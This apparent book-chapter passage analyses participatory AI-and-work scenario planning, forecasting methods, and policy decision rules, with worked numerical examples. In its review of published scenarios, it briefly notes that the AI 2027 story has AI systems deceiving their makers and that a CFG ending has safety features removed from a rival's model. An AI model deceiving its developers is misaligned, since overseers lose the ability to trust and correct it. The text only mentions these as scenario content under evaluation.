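Who has the right to decide is a moral question, and the first difficulty is working out who is affected. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this depends on the decision itself. Suppose an insurer in Vienna is choosing between automating its claims department and moving it to Manila. Office workers in Manila will be affected only if the company seriously considers the move, so nobody can list the people affected before knowing which options are open. Goodin concluded that a strict version of the principle that affected people should have a say would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean almost the whole world. In practice, an organiser can give priority to people who have the most to lose and the least chance of avoiding the loss.

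Workshop participants also don't necessarily represent anyone else. Employees elect their works councillor and can vote her out. A clerk who volunteers for a workshop can describe her own job better than any official, but other clerks did not choose her and cannot replace her. Selecting participants at random makes the group a fairer sample, but it doesn't authorize them to speak for other clerks. What they say is therefore good evidence of what clerks want, but they can't consent on other clerks' behalf.

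Organisers should invite affected people who live elsewhere, by video if necessary, instead of asking participants to imagine their views. A European workshop on AI systems that workers in Kenya help to train, for example, should include some of those workers or their union. Future people cannot attend, and Trowbridge notes that politicians answer only to current voters. Wales has tried to correct this with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which created a commissioner to defend the interests of people not yet born.

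Participants who claim to speak for future generations have a stronger case on some subjects than on others. People in 2075 will almost certainly want good health, enough to live on and the ability to undo their predecessors' mistakes, but nobody knows whether they will mind being treated by an AI doctor. These participants should therefore say which interests they mean, and be most cautious about choices that later generations could not reverse.

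Participants may also have no power over the result. Trowbridge borrows the term "participation-washing" for processes that ask citizens about unimportant matters or ones their answers will not decide. In the review by Barnett and colleagues, 21 of the 59 papers only consulted participants, for example by asking them to rank options, and experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of these. Another 13 let participants change the researchers' options. In 17, participants helped to create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers. Only 5 papers gave participants authority over the outcome, and the remaining 3 involved no participants.

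Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, argued in 1969 that consultation without power lets officials claim they have listened to everyone while nothing changes. By her standard, most of these exercises would not count as real participation. But giving participants more power does not always make a decision more legitimate. In one of the five papers with the most participation, Indigenous people in Namibia and Angola imagined technology for their own communities, so they had a strong claim to decide. If the 17 people at the Berlin workshop had been able to write German law, however, they would have taken a decision away from millions of voters.

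When a decision binds many people who did not take part, participants should be entitled to a response to their proposals, but not to make the decision themselves. The responsible officials should publish which proposals they accept, which they reject and why, early enough for others to challenge those choices. A ministry that has already signed the contract for an AI system cannot make the purchase legitimate by holding a workshop about it, however many people attend.

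## Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Officials who receive a workshop's scenarios usually want to know how likely each one is. Readers of a forecast often can't tell from a bare percentage how the event would come about. An organiser can help both groups by attaching probabilities to finished scenarios, or by building scenarios from experts' answers. Scenarios and probabilities are hard to combine, because a probability needs an event that will clearly have happened or not by a certain date, and people rarely write scenarios that way.

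### Forecasting outcomes under each scenario

One way to attach forecasts to scenarios is to describe a few levels of AI progress, ask experts how likely each level is, and then ask what would happen under each. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its survey of economists, using three descriptions of what AI systems could do by the end of 2030. If progress is slow, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. If it is moderate, AI can handle almost all of the jobs that would take five days, and robots can do the dishes as quickly as people. If it is rapid, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker. The institute told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that law or custom could still delay its use.

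On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. No description will match a given year exactly, so the institute asked which one a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. Only one can be the best match, so each person's three probabilities should add up to 100%.

The economists then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. These are their median forecasts, with growth averaged over the preceding five years.

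| | Latest figure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual economic growth** | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| **Labour force participation** | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| **Wealth held by the richest tenth of households** | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even the forecasts for rapid AI progress have precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in 1939, and that labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. AI experts expected faster growth than the economists did, at 5.3% a year by 2050 if progress is rapid. The economists were very unsure about growth in that case, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050.

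The institute attributes about half of the fall in participation under rapid progress to AI, and describes that half as around 10 million lost jobs. It gets this figure by subtracting the 2050 forecast for rapid progress (55.0%) from the forecast for slow progress (59.2%) and applying the difference to an adult population of 270 million. The researchers acknowledge that the two scenarios may differ in ways other than AI progress. A fall in participation is also not the same as a loss of jobs, because someone who retires at 55 after her shares have done well lowers participation as much as someone who has given up looking for work.

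Knowing which scenario will arrive would remove little of the economists' uncertainty about growth up to 2030. The difference between rapid progress and the other two scenarios accounts for only 5.1% of the variance in their forecasts. Most of the rest comes from each economist's uncertainty about how the economy would respond in a given scenario. Disagreement among the economists about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement connected with the scenarios themselves accounts for 0.3%.

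This calculation probably makes the scenarios look less informative than they are. It treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, so any difference between them counts as uncertainty within a scenario. The researchers also had to remove between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the probabilities fitted to the answers contradicted each other. Two people may also imagine different things by "rapid progress", since the description covers both software and robots. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 16.1% and 0.3%. People who write scenarios about AI and the economy should vary how quickly employers adopt AI and what they do with the savings, as well as how capable AI becomes.

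### Adding up the scenarios

A person who has given a probability for each scenario, and for an event under each scenario, has also given an overall probability for the event. To calculate it, she multiplies each pair and adds the results. For example, an economist might accept the survey's average probabilities for the scenarios and give a large fall in employment a 5% chance if progress is slow, 15% if it is moderate and 50% if it is rapid (these three numbers are invented).

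0.386 × 5% + 0.474 × 15% + 0.140 × 50% = 1.9% + 7.1% + 7.0% = 16%

Rapid progress is the least likely scenario, but it contributes almost half of the risk of a fall in employment. A government that planned only for moderate progress, the most likely scenario, could prepare for the wrong kind of fall, because employment may fall more slowly than under rapid progress and the fall may affect different people. The government would still conclude from its 15% estimate of the risk that it had lost very little by ignoring the other scenarios.

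The sum is valid for one person's probabilities but can be badly wrong for a panel's medians. For example, three hypothetical experts might all think that a large fall in employment could happen only if AI progress is rapid.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of the fall if progress is rapid | Overall chance of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| **Expert B** | 20% | 20% | 4% |
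| **Expert C** | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| **Median** | 20% | 50% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 10%, but the median overall probability is 4%. The medians in the first two columns come from different people, and nobody on the panel holds both views. The averages do not match either. The average chance of rapid progress is 28.3% and the average chance of the fall in that case is 50%. Multiplying them gives 14.2%, but the average overall probability is 12.7%. To make the averages agree, the organiser has to give more weight in the second column to people who think rapid progress is more likely. The second average then becomes 44.7%, and 28.3% of 44.7% is 12.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute weights its respondents in this way when it combines their full distributions.

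The same difficulty appears in the institute's published figures. The economists' median probabilities for the three scenarios were 38.3%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 98.3%. Their median forecasts of unemployment in 2050 were 5% if progress is slow and 6% if it is moderate or rapid. Combining these forecasts using the average weights gives 5.6%, but the median economist's overall forecast was 5.0%. Such mismatches also arise because each economist gave a middle estimate, as likely to be too high as too low. Even one person's overall middle estimate need not equal the weighted average of her middle estimates for each scenario. An organiser who wants figures that add up should ask for the probability of a definite event, such as unemployment above 8%, and calculate each person's total before pooling.

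Doing the sum for each person also reveals contradictions early enough to ask about them. In another invented example, an economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects average growth of 6% if it happens, but 2.5% overall. Her answers imply that growth would average about 0.2% otherwise, which she probably doesn't believe. The institute contacted respondents whose answers conflicted and let them revise, which had little effect on the combined forecasts.

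### Using early events to update a scenario's probability

Most scenarios unfold over decades, so an organiser needs earlier signs of which one is happening. Suppose an event has a 0.6 chance of happening next year if AI progress will be rapid by 2030, and a 0.2 chance if it will not (these numbers are again invented). The economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The probability of both rapid progress and the event is therefore 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.084, and the probability of the event but not rapid progress is 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.172. If the event happens, she should raise her probability of rapid progress to 0.084/(0.084 + 0.172), or about 33%.

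If an event that is three times as likely under rapid progress as under the other outcomes happens, her probability of rapid progress more than doubles, but the other outcomes together are still twice as likely. Her probability of a large fall in employment rises from 16% to 23%, provided the event is evidence about jobs only because it is evidence about AI. If the event doesn't happen, her probability of rapid progress falls to 7.5% and that of a large fall in employment to 13%.

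A single event can mislead, so Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2020 that organisations turn each scenario into a cluster of short-run questions and ask forecasters to answer them. The regional employment agency from the earlier example could do this for its four scenarios of office work in 2036. It would need questions whose answers differ between scenarios.

| By the end of 2029 | Busy offices | The closed door | Changing trades | Empty offices |
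|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adverts for first office jobs fall by a quarter** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Employers announce over 1,000 clerical redundancies in a year** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **The same employers advertise more technical and sales jobs** | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Each scenario has its own pattern of answers to the three questions. In the agency's backcast, the regional parliament had to approve the training money in 2028, before anyone could know the answers. But forecasters can give probabilities for all three in 2027. If they think the first event is likely and the other two are not, the region may be heading for the "closed door" scenario, in which school-leavers cannot find a first job, and the agency can say so before the vote.

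The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a similar approach called future indices. Its researchers break a broad scenario into the forces behind it, find a statistic for each, ask a crowd to forecast the statistics and combine the forecasts into an index. An index is easy to follow from month to month, but it can stay level while two of its parts move in opposite directions. That would be the most important thing for the agency to know, so it should publish the separate forecasts too.

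Organisers can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. If two events are each three times as likely under rapid progress and are otherwise unrelated, seeing both raises the economist's 14% to 59%. If the second event always follows the first, seeing both raises it only to 33%. In the agency's cluster, a recession would reduce adverts for first jobs and for sales staff, whatever AI could do. The agency could guard against this by asking the same questions about jobs that AI hardly affects, such as roofing, and comparing the results.

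### Choosing questions with conditional trees

An organiser can usually think of far more short-run questions than she can pay people to answer. A conditional tree helps her choose. She starts with the long-run question and asks an expert which event in the next year or two would change his answer most. She then asks him to suppose that event has happened and name the next one that would change his answer most. She adds another branch by repeating this for the case in which the first event has not happened. Tegan McCaslin, Ezra Karger and colleagues developed the method to find short-run questions about AI and human extinction.

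The value of a question depends on how far each answer would move the forecast and how likely each answer is. If the current forecast is p, the event has a probability q, and the forecast would become p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it did not, the expected improvement in the Brier score is

q(p₁ − p)² + (1 − q)(p₀ − p)²

The table applies this to the economist's 16% forecast of a large fall in employment. All three rows are invented, and the first is the event already described.

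| Short-run event | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it does not | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The early sign of rapid progress** | 26% | 23% | 13% | 0.002 |
| **An AI system runs a large company for a year** | 1% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.002 |
| **A third of large employers stop hiring clerks** | 30% | 37% | 7% | 0.019 |

The second event would be sensational, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is no more valuable than asking about the first. Asking about the third is about ten times as valuable. It concerns employers' behaviour, which the economists were most uncertain about.

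Each new level of a tree doubles the number of branches, so three levels give eight endings. Experts also have to imagine increasingly specific situations. Two levels are probably enough for most purposes, especially since the organiser can start again once the first question has resolved. She should also build trees with people who disagree, as in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, because a tree from only one side would miss many of the questions that matter to the other.

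### Building scenarios from experts' answers

Experts can also answer questions first, and the organiser then builds scenarios from their answers. In a Delphi-based scenario study, experts receive short statements about the future, such as "By 2035, most insurers settle claims without human staff". Over several rounds, they rate how likely each statement is, how much it would matter and often how desirable it would be. The organiser groups the statements that most experts consider likely into a main scenario and uses the unlikely or disputed ones for alternatives.

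When a scenario is built from statements that experts have rated, every sentence has a rating and readers can see where the experts disagreed. But this method risks the conjunction fallacy, because someone may describe the main scenario as likely when only its separate parts are. Some statements may also be incompatible, because experts rated them separately. An organiser can reduce both problems by asking experts to rate the statements again, assuming that the most important one has come true.

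Ross Gruetzemacher, who later studied the Intelligence Rising games, proposed a more ambitious combination called judgmental distillation mapping. The organiser collects many forecasts of separate AI technologies and combines them in a map that shows which developments would lead to which others, with a range of probable dates for each. A scenario is then a route through the map. If one technology arrives late, the organiser can see which routes it delays. With a written story, she would have to start again. But the map depends on the links between technologies, and experts may be less sure about those than about the dates.

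### Checking consistency with cross-impact balance

Another method, cross-impact balance, tests whether the parts of a scenario support each other. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced it in 2006. The organiser lists the main factors and a few possible states for each. In a simple example, the three factors might be AI's abilities, employers' adoption of AI and public trust in it. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3.

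| If this is the case | Effect on wide adoption | Effect on high trust |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is highly capable** | +2 | −2 |
| **AI has modest abilities** | −2 | +2 |
| **Adoption is wide** | | +1 |
| **Adoption is limited** | | −1 |
| **Trust is high** | +1 | |
| **Trust is low** | −1 | |

Limited adoption and low trust receive the opposite scores, and none of the other factors influences AI's abilities. To test a scenario, the organiser adds up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

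One possible scenario combines highly capable AI, wide adoption and high trust. Wide adoption scores 2 + 1 = 3, so it fits. High trust scores −2 + 1 = −1, lower than low trust's score of 1, so the scenario fails. If trust is low instead, wide adoption still scores 2 − 1 = 1 and low trust scores 1, so the scenario passes. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other one that passes has modest AI, limited adoption and high trust.

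Suppose the experts decide that distrust affects employers more than they first thought, and change the last score in the adoption column from −1 to −3. When AI is highly capable and trust is low, wide adoption now scores 2 − 3 = −1 and fails. The consistent future becomes one in which few employers use highly capable AI, instead of one in which AI is widely adopted. Changing a single score was enough to cause this, so the organiser should tell readers which scores have this much influence.

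The method becomes laborious as the number of factors grows. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used 15 factors with three states each to study German energy. That gives more than 14 million possible scenarios and requires 1,890 scores. They had a language model play five experts who argued about every score and gave a confidence level for each. They then varied the scores at random, more widely where confidence was low, and counted how often a scenario stayed consistent. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and five characters played by one model may share errors. But the random variation would be just as useful with scores from people.

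Such trials only show how much a scenario's consistency depends on the exact scores, so staying consistent in 80% of them does not mean a scenario has an 80% chance of happening. Ross and Ross also warn that a scenario can pass the test and still not make a coherent story. The scores contain no dates, for instance, so the test cannot detect that a law takes effect before the election that made it possible. After the test, an organiser therefore needs someone to write out the scenario's events in order.

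### What four published projects joined

Four recent projects on AI's future have combined scenarios with numbers to different degrees. Specialists produced all four, so none shows how well forecasts can be attached to scenarios made by the people AI affects.

| Project | Scenarios | Numbers attached | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK government, *AI Scenarios 2030*** | Five futures for 2030 | Scores from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties | Likelihoods |
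| **Centre for Future Generations** | Five storylines, each with two endings | Yearly estimates of computing power and automated AI research | Likelihoods |
| **Foresight Institute, *AI Pathways*** | Two futures that people might choose | Forecasting questions about milestones | Any forecast of the two futures themselves |
| ***AI 2027*** | One storyline with two endings | Dates and quantities, which the authors later graded | Futures with slower progress |

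The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. More than 70 experts helped identify five uncertainties for the 2023 set, each with two extremes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. For the new set, the team added a sixth uncertainty by separating AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. This was sensible because the economists disagreed so much about the effects of a given level of AI.

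The scenarios leave out any new policy by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. The Government Office for Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, and says the real future will contain elements of each. Without probabilities, a department can still test whether a training scheme would survive an economic slump or a sudden rise in unemployment, but it would struggle to weigh the scheme's costs against its expected benefits.

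The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously. It did estimate how the computing power behind the largest AI model would grow in each storyline, and how the ability of AI systems to do AI research would develop. Its researchers chose an initial growth rate for computing power to suit each storyline, from a factor of 2.5 a year if progress stalls to 3.5 if it takes off.

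These numbers make the storylines easier to compare, but they are a poor way to tell which one is happening. The arms race storyline has a growth factor of 3.25, so in the first year its largest model would use only about 7% less computing power than the largest model in the take-off storyline. Outsiders' estimates are rarely precise enough to detect that difference. The Centre for Future Generations describes its figures for automated research as illustrations, and the growth factors are best read as illustrations too.

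The Foresight Institute published two futures that it thought people mentioned often but seldom described. In one, societies rely on powerful AI tools that cannot act much on their own. In the other, decentralised groups develop technologies that mainly protect people. The institute interviewed experts, then worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones on the way to each future. A $5,000 prize went to the best comments on the questions, not the most accurate forecasts. This was a reasonable way to collect arguments about new scenarios, but it gave forecasters no financial reason to get the probabilities right.

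A milestone helps forecasters judge which future is coming only if it is much less likely in the other futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters initially give the future with AI tools a 20% chance, and that a milestone has an 80% chance of being reached in that future and a 70% chance otherwise. Reaching the milestone raises the probability of that future only to 22%. When people want a future that has a low probability, the low probability is a reason to find out what makes that future unlikely, and possibly to work on changing it.

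*AI 2027* is the most testable of the scenarios, because it gives dates and quantities for AI progress from 2025 onwards. In early 2026 its authors compared its account of 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress on the measurable parts had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. Few scenario writers have publicly checked their work like this. The comparison provides some evidence of how well the authors judge short-run progress, and it suggests that later events would happen later than in the story, if at all. It provides hardly any evidence about whether AI systems would eventually deceive their makers, as they do in the story, because nothing in the account of 2025 depended on that. The authors also chose which of their claims to grade, so an independent assessment would have been better.

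### Overlaps and gaps

Probabilities for a set of scenarios are meaningful only if exactly one of the scenarios will happen. The Government Office for Science groups its five futures by how capable AI becomes. In the first group, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most of these tasks and outperforms them in certain domains. A system that was better than people at a quarter of tasks and equally good at the rest would fit both descriptions. This overlap does no harm when a department uses the scenarios to test a policy. But if the department asked its staff for probabilities, they could reasonably give numbers that added up to more than 100%, and nobody could tell in 2031 whose forecasts had been right.

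An organiser can remove overlaps by setting thresholds, or by asking which description will match best, as in the economists' survey. Gaps are harder to notice. Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 give 15,625 combinations, and five scenarios represent five of them. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI leads to wider adoption, which leaves out an important possibility: very capable AI might spread slowly because of laws, costs or habits. Many economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave slow adoption as a reason for expecting modest growth even when AI advances quickly. A department that tested its policies only against the five scenarios would therefore miss a future that many economists consider realistic.

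Rules for discarding combinations can also create gaps. One rule at the Centre for Future Generations excludes combinations with a race between the US and Chinese governments unless AI can already speed up AI research considerably. This rule alone removes 128 of the project's 512 combinations. But governments could start a race because they expect such AI, before anyone has built it.

Another rule excludes futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and no international agreement exists. The researchers considered this combination impossible, and it is if the leading developer is American. But a Chinese developer with a lead of at least a year could satisfy all three conditions, so the rule, read literally, also removes some futures in which China leads, which the researchers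 may not have intended. An organiser can catch such mistakes by asking someone who did not write the rules to invent a story for each kind of future the rules exclude.

### Stories too detailed to score

Scenario writers add detail to help readers imagine living in a future, but most of that detail makes a forecast harder to score. In the UK government's *Slow Burn* scenario, AI progress slows after 2028, a fall in technology shares that year temporarily reduces economic growth, and populist parties campaign against AI. If progress slowed but shares kept rising, it would be unclear whether the scenario had happened. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is even more detailed. In one of its endings, a company's new AI system makes the leading chipmaker's shares jump by 20%, and a research group removes the safety features of a rival's model in December 2027.

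The probability that every event in the scenario happens is practically zero, but a minister cannot use that to decide whether to prepare for widespread automated hacking. If an organiser asks for a probability anyway, respondents will probably answer an easier question, such as how likely something similar is. One person may count any year with more hacking while another may require the whole chain of events, so the average of their answers would not be the probability of any particular outcome.

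The best remedy is to separate a scenario's definition from its illustrations. The definition should be two or three conditions with dates and sources, and the writers can add any other details they like. For the story about hacking, the conditions might be that a highly capable AI model is free to download by 2028 and that reported losses from cybercrime double within the following year. Forecasters would give a probability for those conditions only, so the chipmaker's shares could stay in the story without anyone having to score them.

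### Concerns that cannot be scored

Attaching forecasts to scenarios favours outcomes that are already measured. People at a workshop may worry most about losing their say at work or becoming lonely, but organisers tend to leave those worries out when they turn a scenario into questions that official statistics can answer. They may not notice the omission, because the remaining questions are good ones.

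The specialists' projects already show how this can happen, although their reasons were different. The Centre for Future Generations left both job loss and a public backlash against AI out of its nine conditions. It excluded the backlash because it regarded it as a cause of other conditions. That makes sense for reducing the number of combinations, but neither of the two developments most people would notice first now helps to define a scenario. The Government Office for Science's six uncertainties do not focus on several social effects, including loneliness, the quality of jobs and engagement in education, so it advises policymakers to work these out for themselves.

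A numerical forecast also does not always capture the concern behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists how satisfied Americans would be with their lives in 2050, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their median answers were 6.7 if AI progress is slow and 6.5 if it is rapid. This small difference could mean that AI would hardly affect people's lives, or that large gains for some would offset large losses for others. The average does not show which, and a clerk who feared that her work would become pointless would learn nothing from it.

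Forecasts about some concerns that lack data can be scored if someone starts to measure those concerns. Suppose clerks at the employment agency's workshop say they dread being managed by software they cannot question. No official figure exists, but the agency could add a question to its yearly survey asking employees whether a person would reconsider a decision that software had made about them. Forecasters could then estimate the share who will say yes in 2030 under each of the four scenarios. The clerks should approve the wording first, since a question chosen because it is easy to measure may miss what they meant.

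Other concerns will have no forecast, either because no question captures them or because people disagree about what would count as an answer. The agency should print these next to the forecasts, in the participants' own words, and explain why each has no number. If it leaves them out, members of the regional parliament will compare training schemes only by their effect on employment, and will probably assume that the clerks asked for nothing else.

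## Choosing policies with forecasts and scenarios

Suppose a regional parliament has the employment agency's forecasts and knows the clerks' concerns. To choose a training policy, it also needs a list of options, an estimate of each option's effects, and a view of which outcomes matter most. Sarma and colleagues add financial, institutional and political limits to this list, along with how much risk the decision-maker will accept. They point out that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose different policies.

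| What the decision needs | What experts can supply | What participants can supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Options** | Policies tried elsewhere, with their costs and legal limits | Measures that would help them, and reasons a scheme might fail locally |
| **Effects** | Estimates of how each option would change jobs, pay or risk | Whether they would use the scheme |
| **Values** | An account of which goals conflict | What they would give up, and for what |

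Experts' policy preferences do not follow from their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise US labour force participation more than any other policy in the survey, by 1 or 2 percentage points by 2030, but only about one in seven supported it. They expected better unemployment insurance to change neither participation nor economic growth, yet 62.3% favoured it, some because they thought it would keep society stable. A minister has good reason to trust economists on how a policy would affect participation, but much less reason to let them decide how much stability matters.

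### Asking the public who should do what

A survey can collect options from non-specialists much more cheaply than a workshop. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had 40 people in the United States read short stories, written by GPT-4, about harms from generative AI in the media. For each story, participants proposed four actions and named who should take them. The researchers merged duplicates and removed most suggestions that no policy could carry out, such as asking families to talk about the news together. This left 228 pairs of an actor and an action, covering ten kinds of harm. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with a selection of the pairs and how urgent each one was.

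The most frequent proposals were not always the highest rated. Government was the actor in 27% of the pairs, more than anyone else, but in only 10% of the high-priority pairs. News publishers were the actor in 36% of the high-priority pairs. Participants wanted fact-checking most and ranked bans and strict limits on AI near the bottom. Counting suggestions alone would have missed the idea that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation systems. Only one person had suggested it, but the raters gave it an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7.

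The raters were divided over some proposals. The statement that employers should not replace human jobs with AI had an average agreement of 5.08, but its standard deviation was 2.23, compared with a typical value of 1.5.

The sample was not representative, and participants could rate every proposal "high priority" because they did not have to choose between them. In total, 48% of their ratings were "high priority". An organiser could instead give each person 100 points to divide between the proposals. The participants also had no way to know what each action would achieve, or whether it was legal. Barnett and colleagues warn that one popular type of proposal, punishing people who spread false information, could lead to mass censorship. The ranked list is therefore best used as a set of options for experts to examine.

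### A forecast given a law is not the law's effect

An ordinary conditional forecast can give the wrong answer about what a policy would achieve, even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a country may pass a law that requires companies to test AI systems before release (the numbers here are invented). There is a 30% chance of a crisis, in which AI is already causing serious trouble. Parliament would pass the law in 80% of crises and 10% of calm periods. The law reduces the chance of a major accident from 50% to 40% in a crisis, and from 10% to 5% in a calm period, so it helps in both.

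An organiser now asks how likely an accident is if the law passes. The law has a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 chance of passing, and crises account for 0.24 of that. Learning that the law has passed therefore raises the probability of a crisis from 30% to 0.24/0.31, or 77%, while learning that it has not passed lowers the probability to 9%.

| | Chance of a crisis | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
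| **Forecast if the law passes** | 77% | 32% |
| **Forecast if it does not pass** | 9% | 13% |
| **Parliament passes it whatever the circumstances** | 30% | 15.5% |
| **Parliament rejects it whatever the circumstances** | 30% | 22% |

The law lowers the risk of an accident from 22% to 15.5%, but the top two rows make it look dangerous. Those forecasts are still correct. An insurer that knows only that the country has passed the law should put the probability of an accident at 32%. But a member of parliament deciding how to vote needs the bottom two rows.

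The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If only rich and well-run countries pay for retraining, forecasts for countries that retrain their workers will be favorable even if the workers learn nothing from the courses.

### Wording questions about policies

An organiser who wants a policy's effect can do four things.

- **Break the link with circumstances.** Ask experts to suppose that parliament drew lots to decide whether to pass the law, so that its passage tells them nothing about AI.
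- **Fix the background.** Ask about a crisis and a calm period separately, then weight the answers by 30% and 70%, the probabilities before anyone knows how parliament will vote.
- **Describe both alternatives.** State when the law would take effect, and which rules would apply without it.
- **Check how people understood the question.** Ask how likely a crisis was on the day before the vote, first supposing that the law passed and then that it failed. If an expert gives different answers, she is treating the vote as a clue.

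The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what would happen by 2030 if the United States adopted exactly one of six policies by the end of 2026. It told them to ignore the political and other conditions under which each policy might be adopted. The instruction mattered because many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make some policies more likely, especially a universal basic income. Without the instruction, they might have forecast low labor force participation under a basic income partly because they took its adoption as a sign of rapid progress. Some may have done so anyway, since the question itself used an ordinary "if".

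The retraining policy, which the economists supported most, would offer unemployed people from industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for up to two years of courses. A payroll tax of 0.5% would pay for it. The median economist expected the policy to add 0.5 percentage points to participation in 2030 and 0.1 points to annual growth, or 1 point and 0.2 points if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that one point of participation is about 2.76 million people. A gain of that size would make up a little less than half of the difference between the economists' forecasts of participation in 2030 under slow and rapid progress. Several economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI would improve.

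Nobody can score such an estimate directly, because the country either adopts the policy or does not. But if a government tries the policy in randomly chosen districts, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict the difference between those districts and the others. Past programmes also provide evidence. The survey's working paper cites research by Hyman, Kovak and Leive on US support for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. They compared people on either side of an eligibility limit and found that the support shortened unemployment by almost four months and raised total earnings by over $18,000. This is compatible with the economists' forecast that better unemployment insurance would not change national participation, since a programme can help the people it reaches without noticeably changing a national rate.

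### Expected value and regret

When the policies' effects differ between scenarios, the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing a policy. Suppose the employment agency is comparing policy A, which trains clerks for skilled office jobs that use AI, with policy B, which pays for shorter courses in many trades. The table shows invented net benefits for each policy in millions of euros.

| | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
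|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 10 | 6 | −10 |
| **Policy B** | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A policy's expected value is its average benefit, weighted by the probability of each scenario. The economists' probabilities were about 39%, 47% and 14%. With these weights, A is worth 0.39 × 10 + 0.47 × 6 − 0.14 × 10 = 5.32 and B is worth 4.19, so the agency should choose A. With weights of 28%, 49% and 23%, A is worth only 3.44 and B is worth 4.03, so it should choose B. The second set of weights comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members were predicting each scenario's share of a future vote. An agency that mistook these shares for probabilities could therefore choose a different policy.

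The agency can calculate how likely rapid progress must be for B to be the better choice, rather than argue about exact probabilities. Compared with A, B loses 6 if progress is slow and 1 if it is moderate, but gains 12 if it is rapid. With either set of weights for the relative chances of slow and moderate progress, A is better if the probability of rapid progress is below about 20%. At least three-quarters of the economists put that probability at 20% or less.

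The agency can do the same with values. The loss of 10 might include the cost of the courses but not the disappointment of clerks who spent two years training for jobs that no longer exist. With the economists' weights, A remains the better choice until the loss reaches about 18. The agency can ask clerks whether the wasted years are that serious, a question that is easier to discuss than an abstract one about fairness.

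Another rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same scenario. If progress is rapid, an agency that chose A gets −10 when it could have had 2, a regret of 12. The largest regret from choosing B is 6, which occurs if progress is slow. The rule therefore selects B, whatever the probabilities of the scenarios.

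This is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but the rule would still select B if rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance. The rule's choice can also change when someone adds an option that nobody should choose. If someone proposed policy C, which would yield 20, 0 and −20, the best result under slow progress would become 20, and B's largest regret would rise to 16. A's would remain 12 and C's would be 22, so the agency would reject C but switch from B to A.

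Both rules take the pace of AI progress as given. This is reasonable for a regional agency, but some policies are meant to change that pace. One of the six policies in the economists' survey was a US programme to spend about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely each scenario would be if that programme went ahead. A government considering such a policy needs a separate set of probabilities for each option.

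### Robust decision-making and its critics

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems where people cannot agree on probabilities. An analyst builds a computer model of how a plan would perform and runs it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. She then looks for a simple description of the cases in which the plan fails. The decision-maker changes the plan to deal with those cases, and the analyst tests it again. They wait until the end to discuss whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing.

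The agency could test its plan for 2,000 training places a year in this way. The plan provides just enough places if the region loses 5,000 office jobs a year and 3,000 people retire or leave by choice. If only 1,500 people retire or leave, the plan falls short if losses exceed 3,500. The agency would learn that it needs to forecast retirements as carefully as automation. It might also contract with private colleges for extra places that it pays for only if it needs them.

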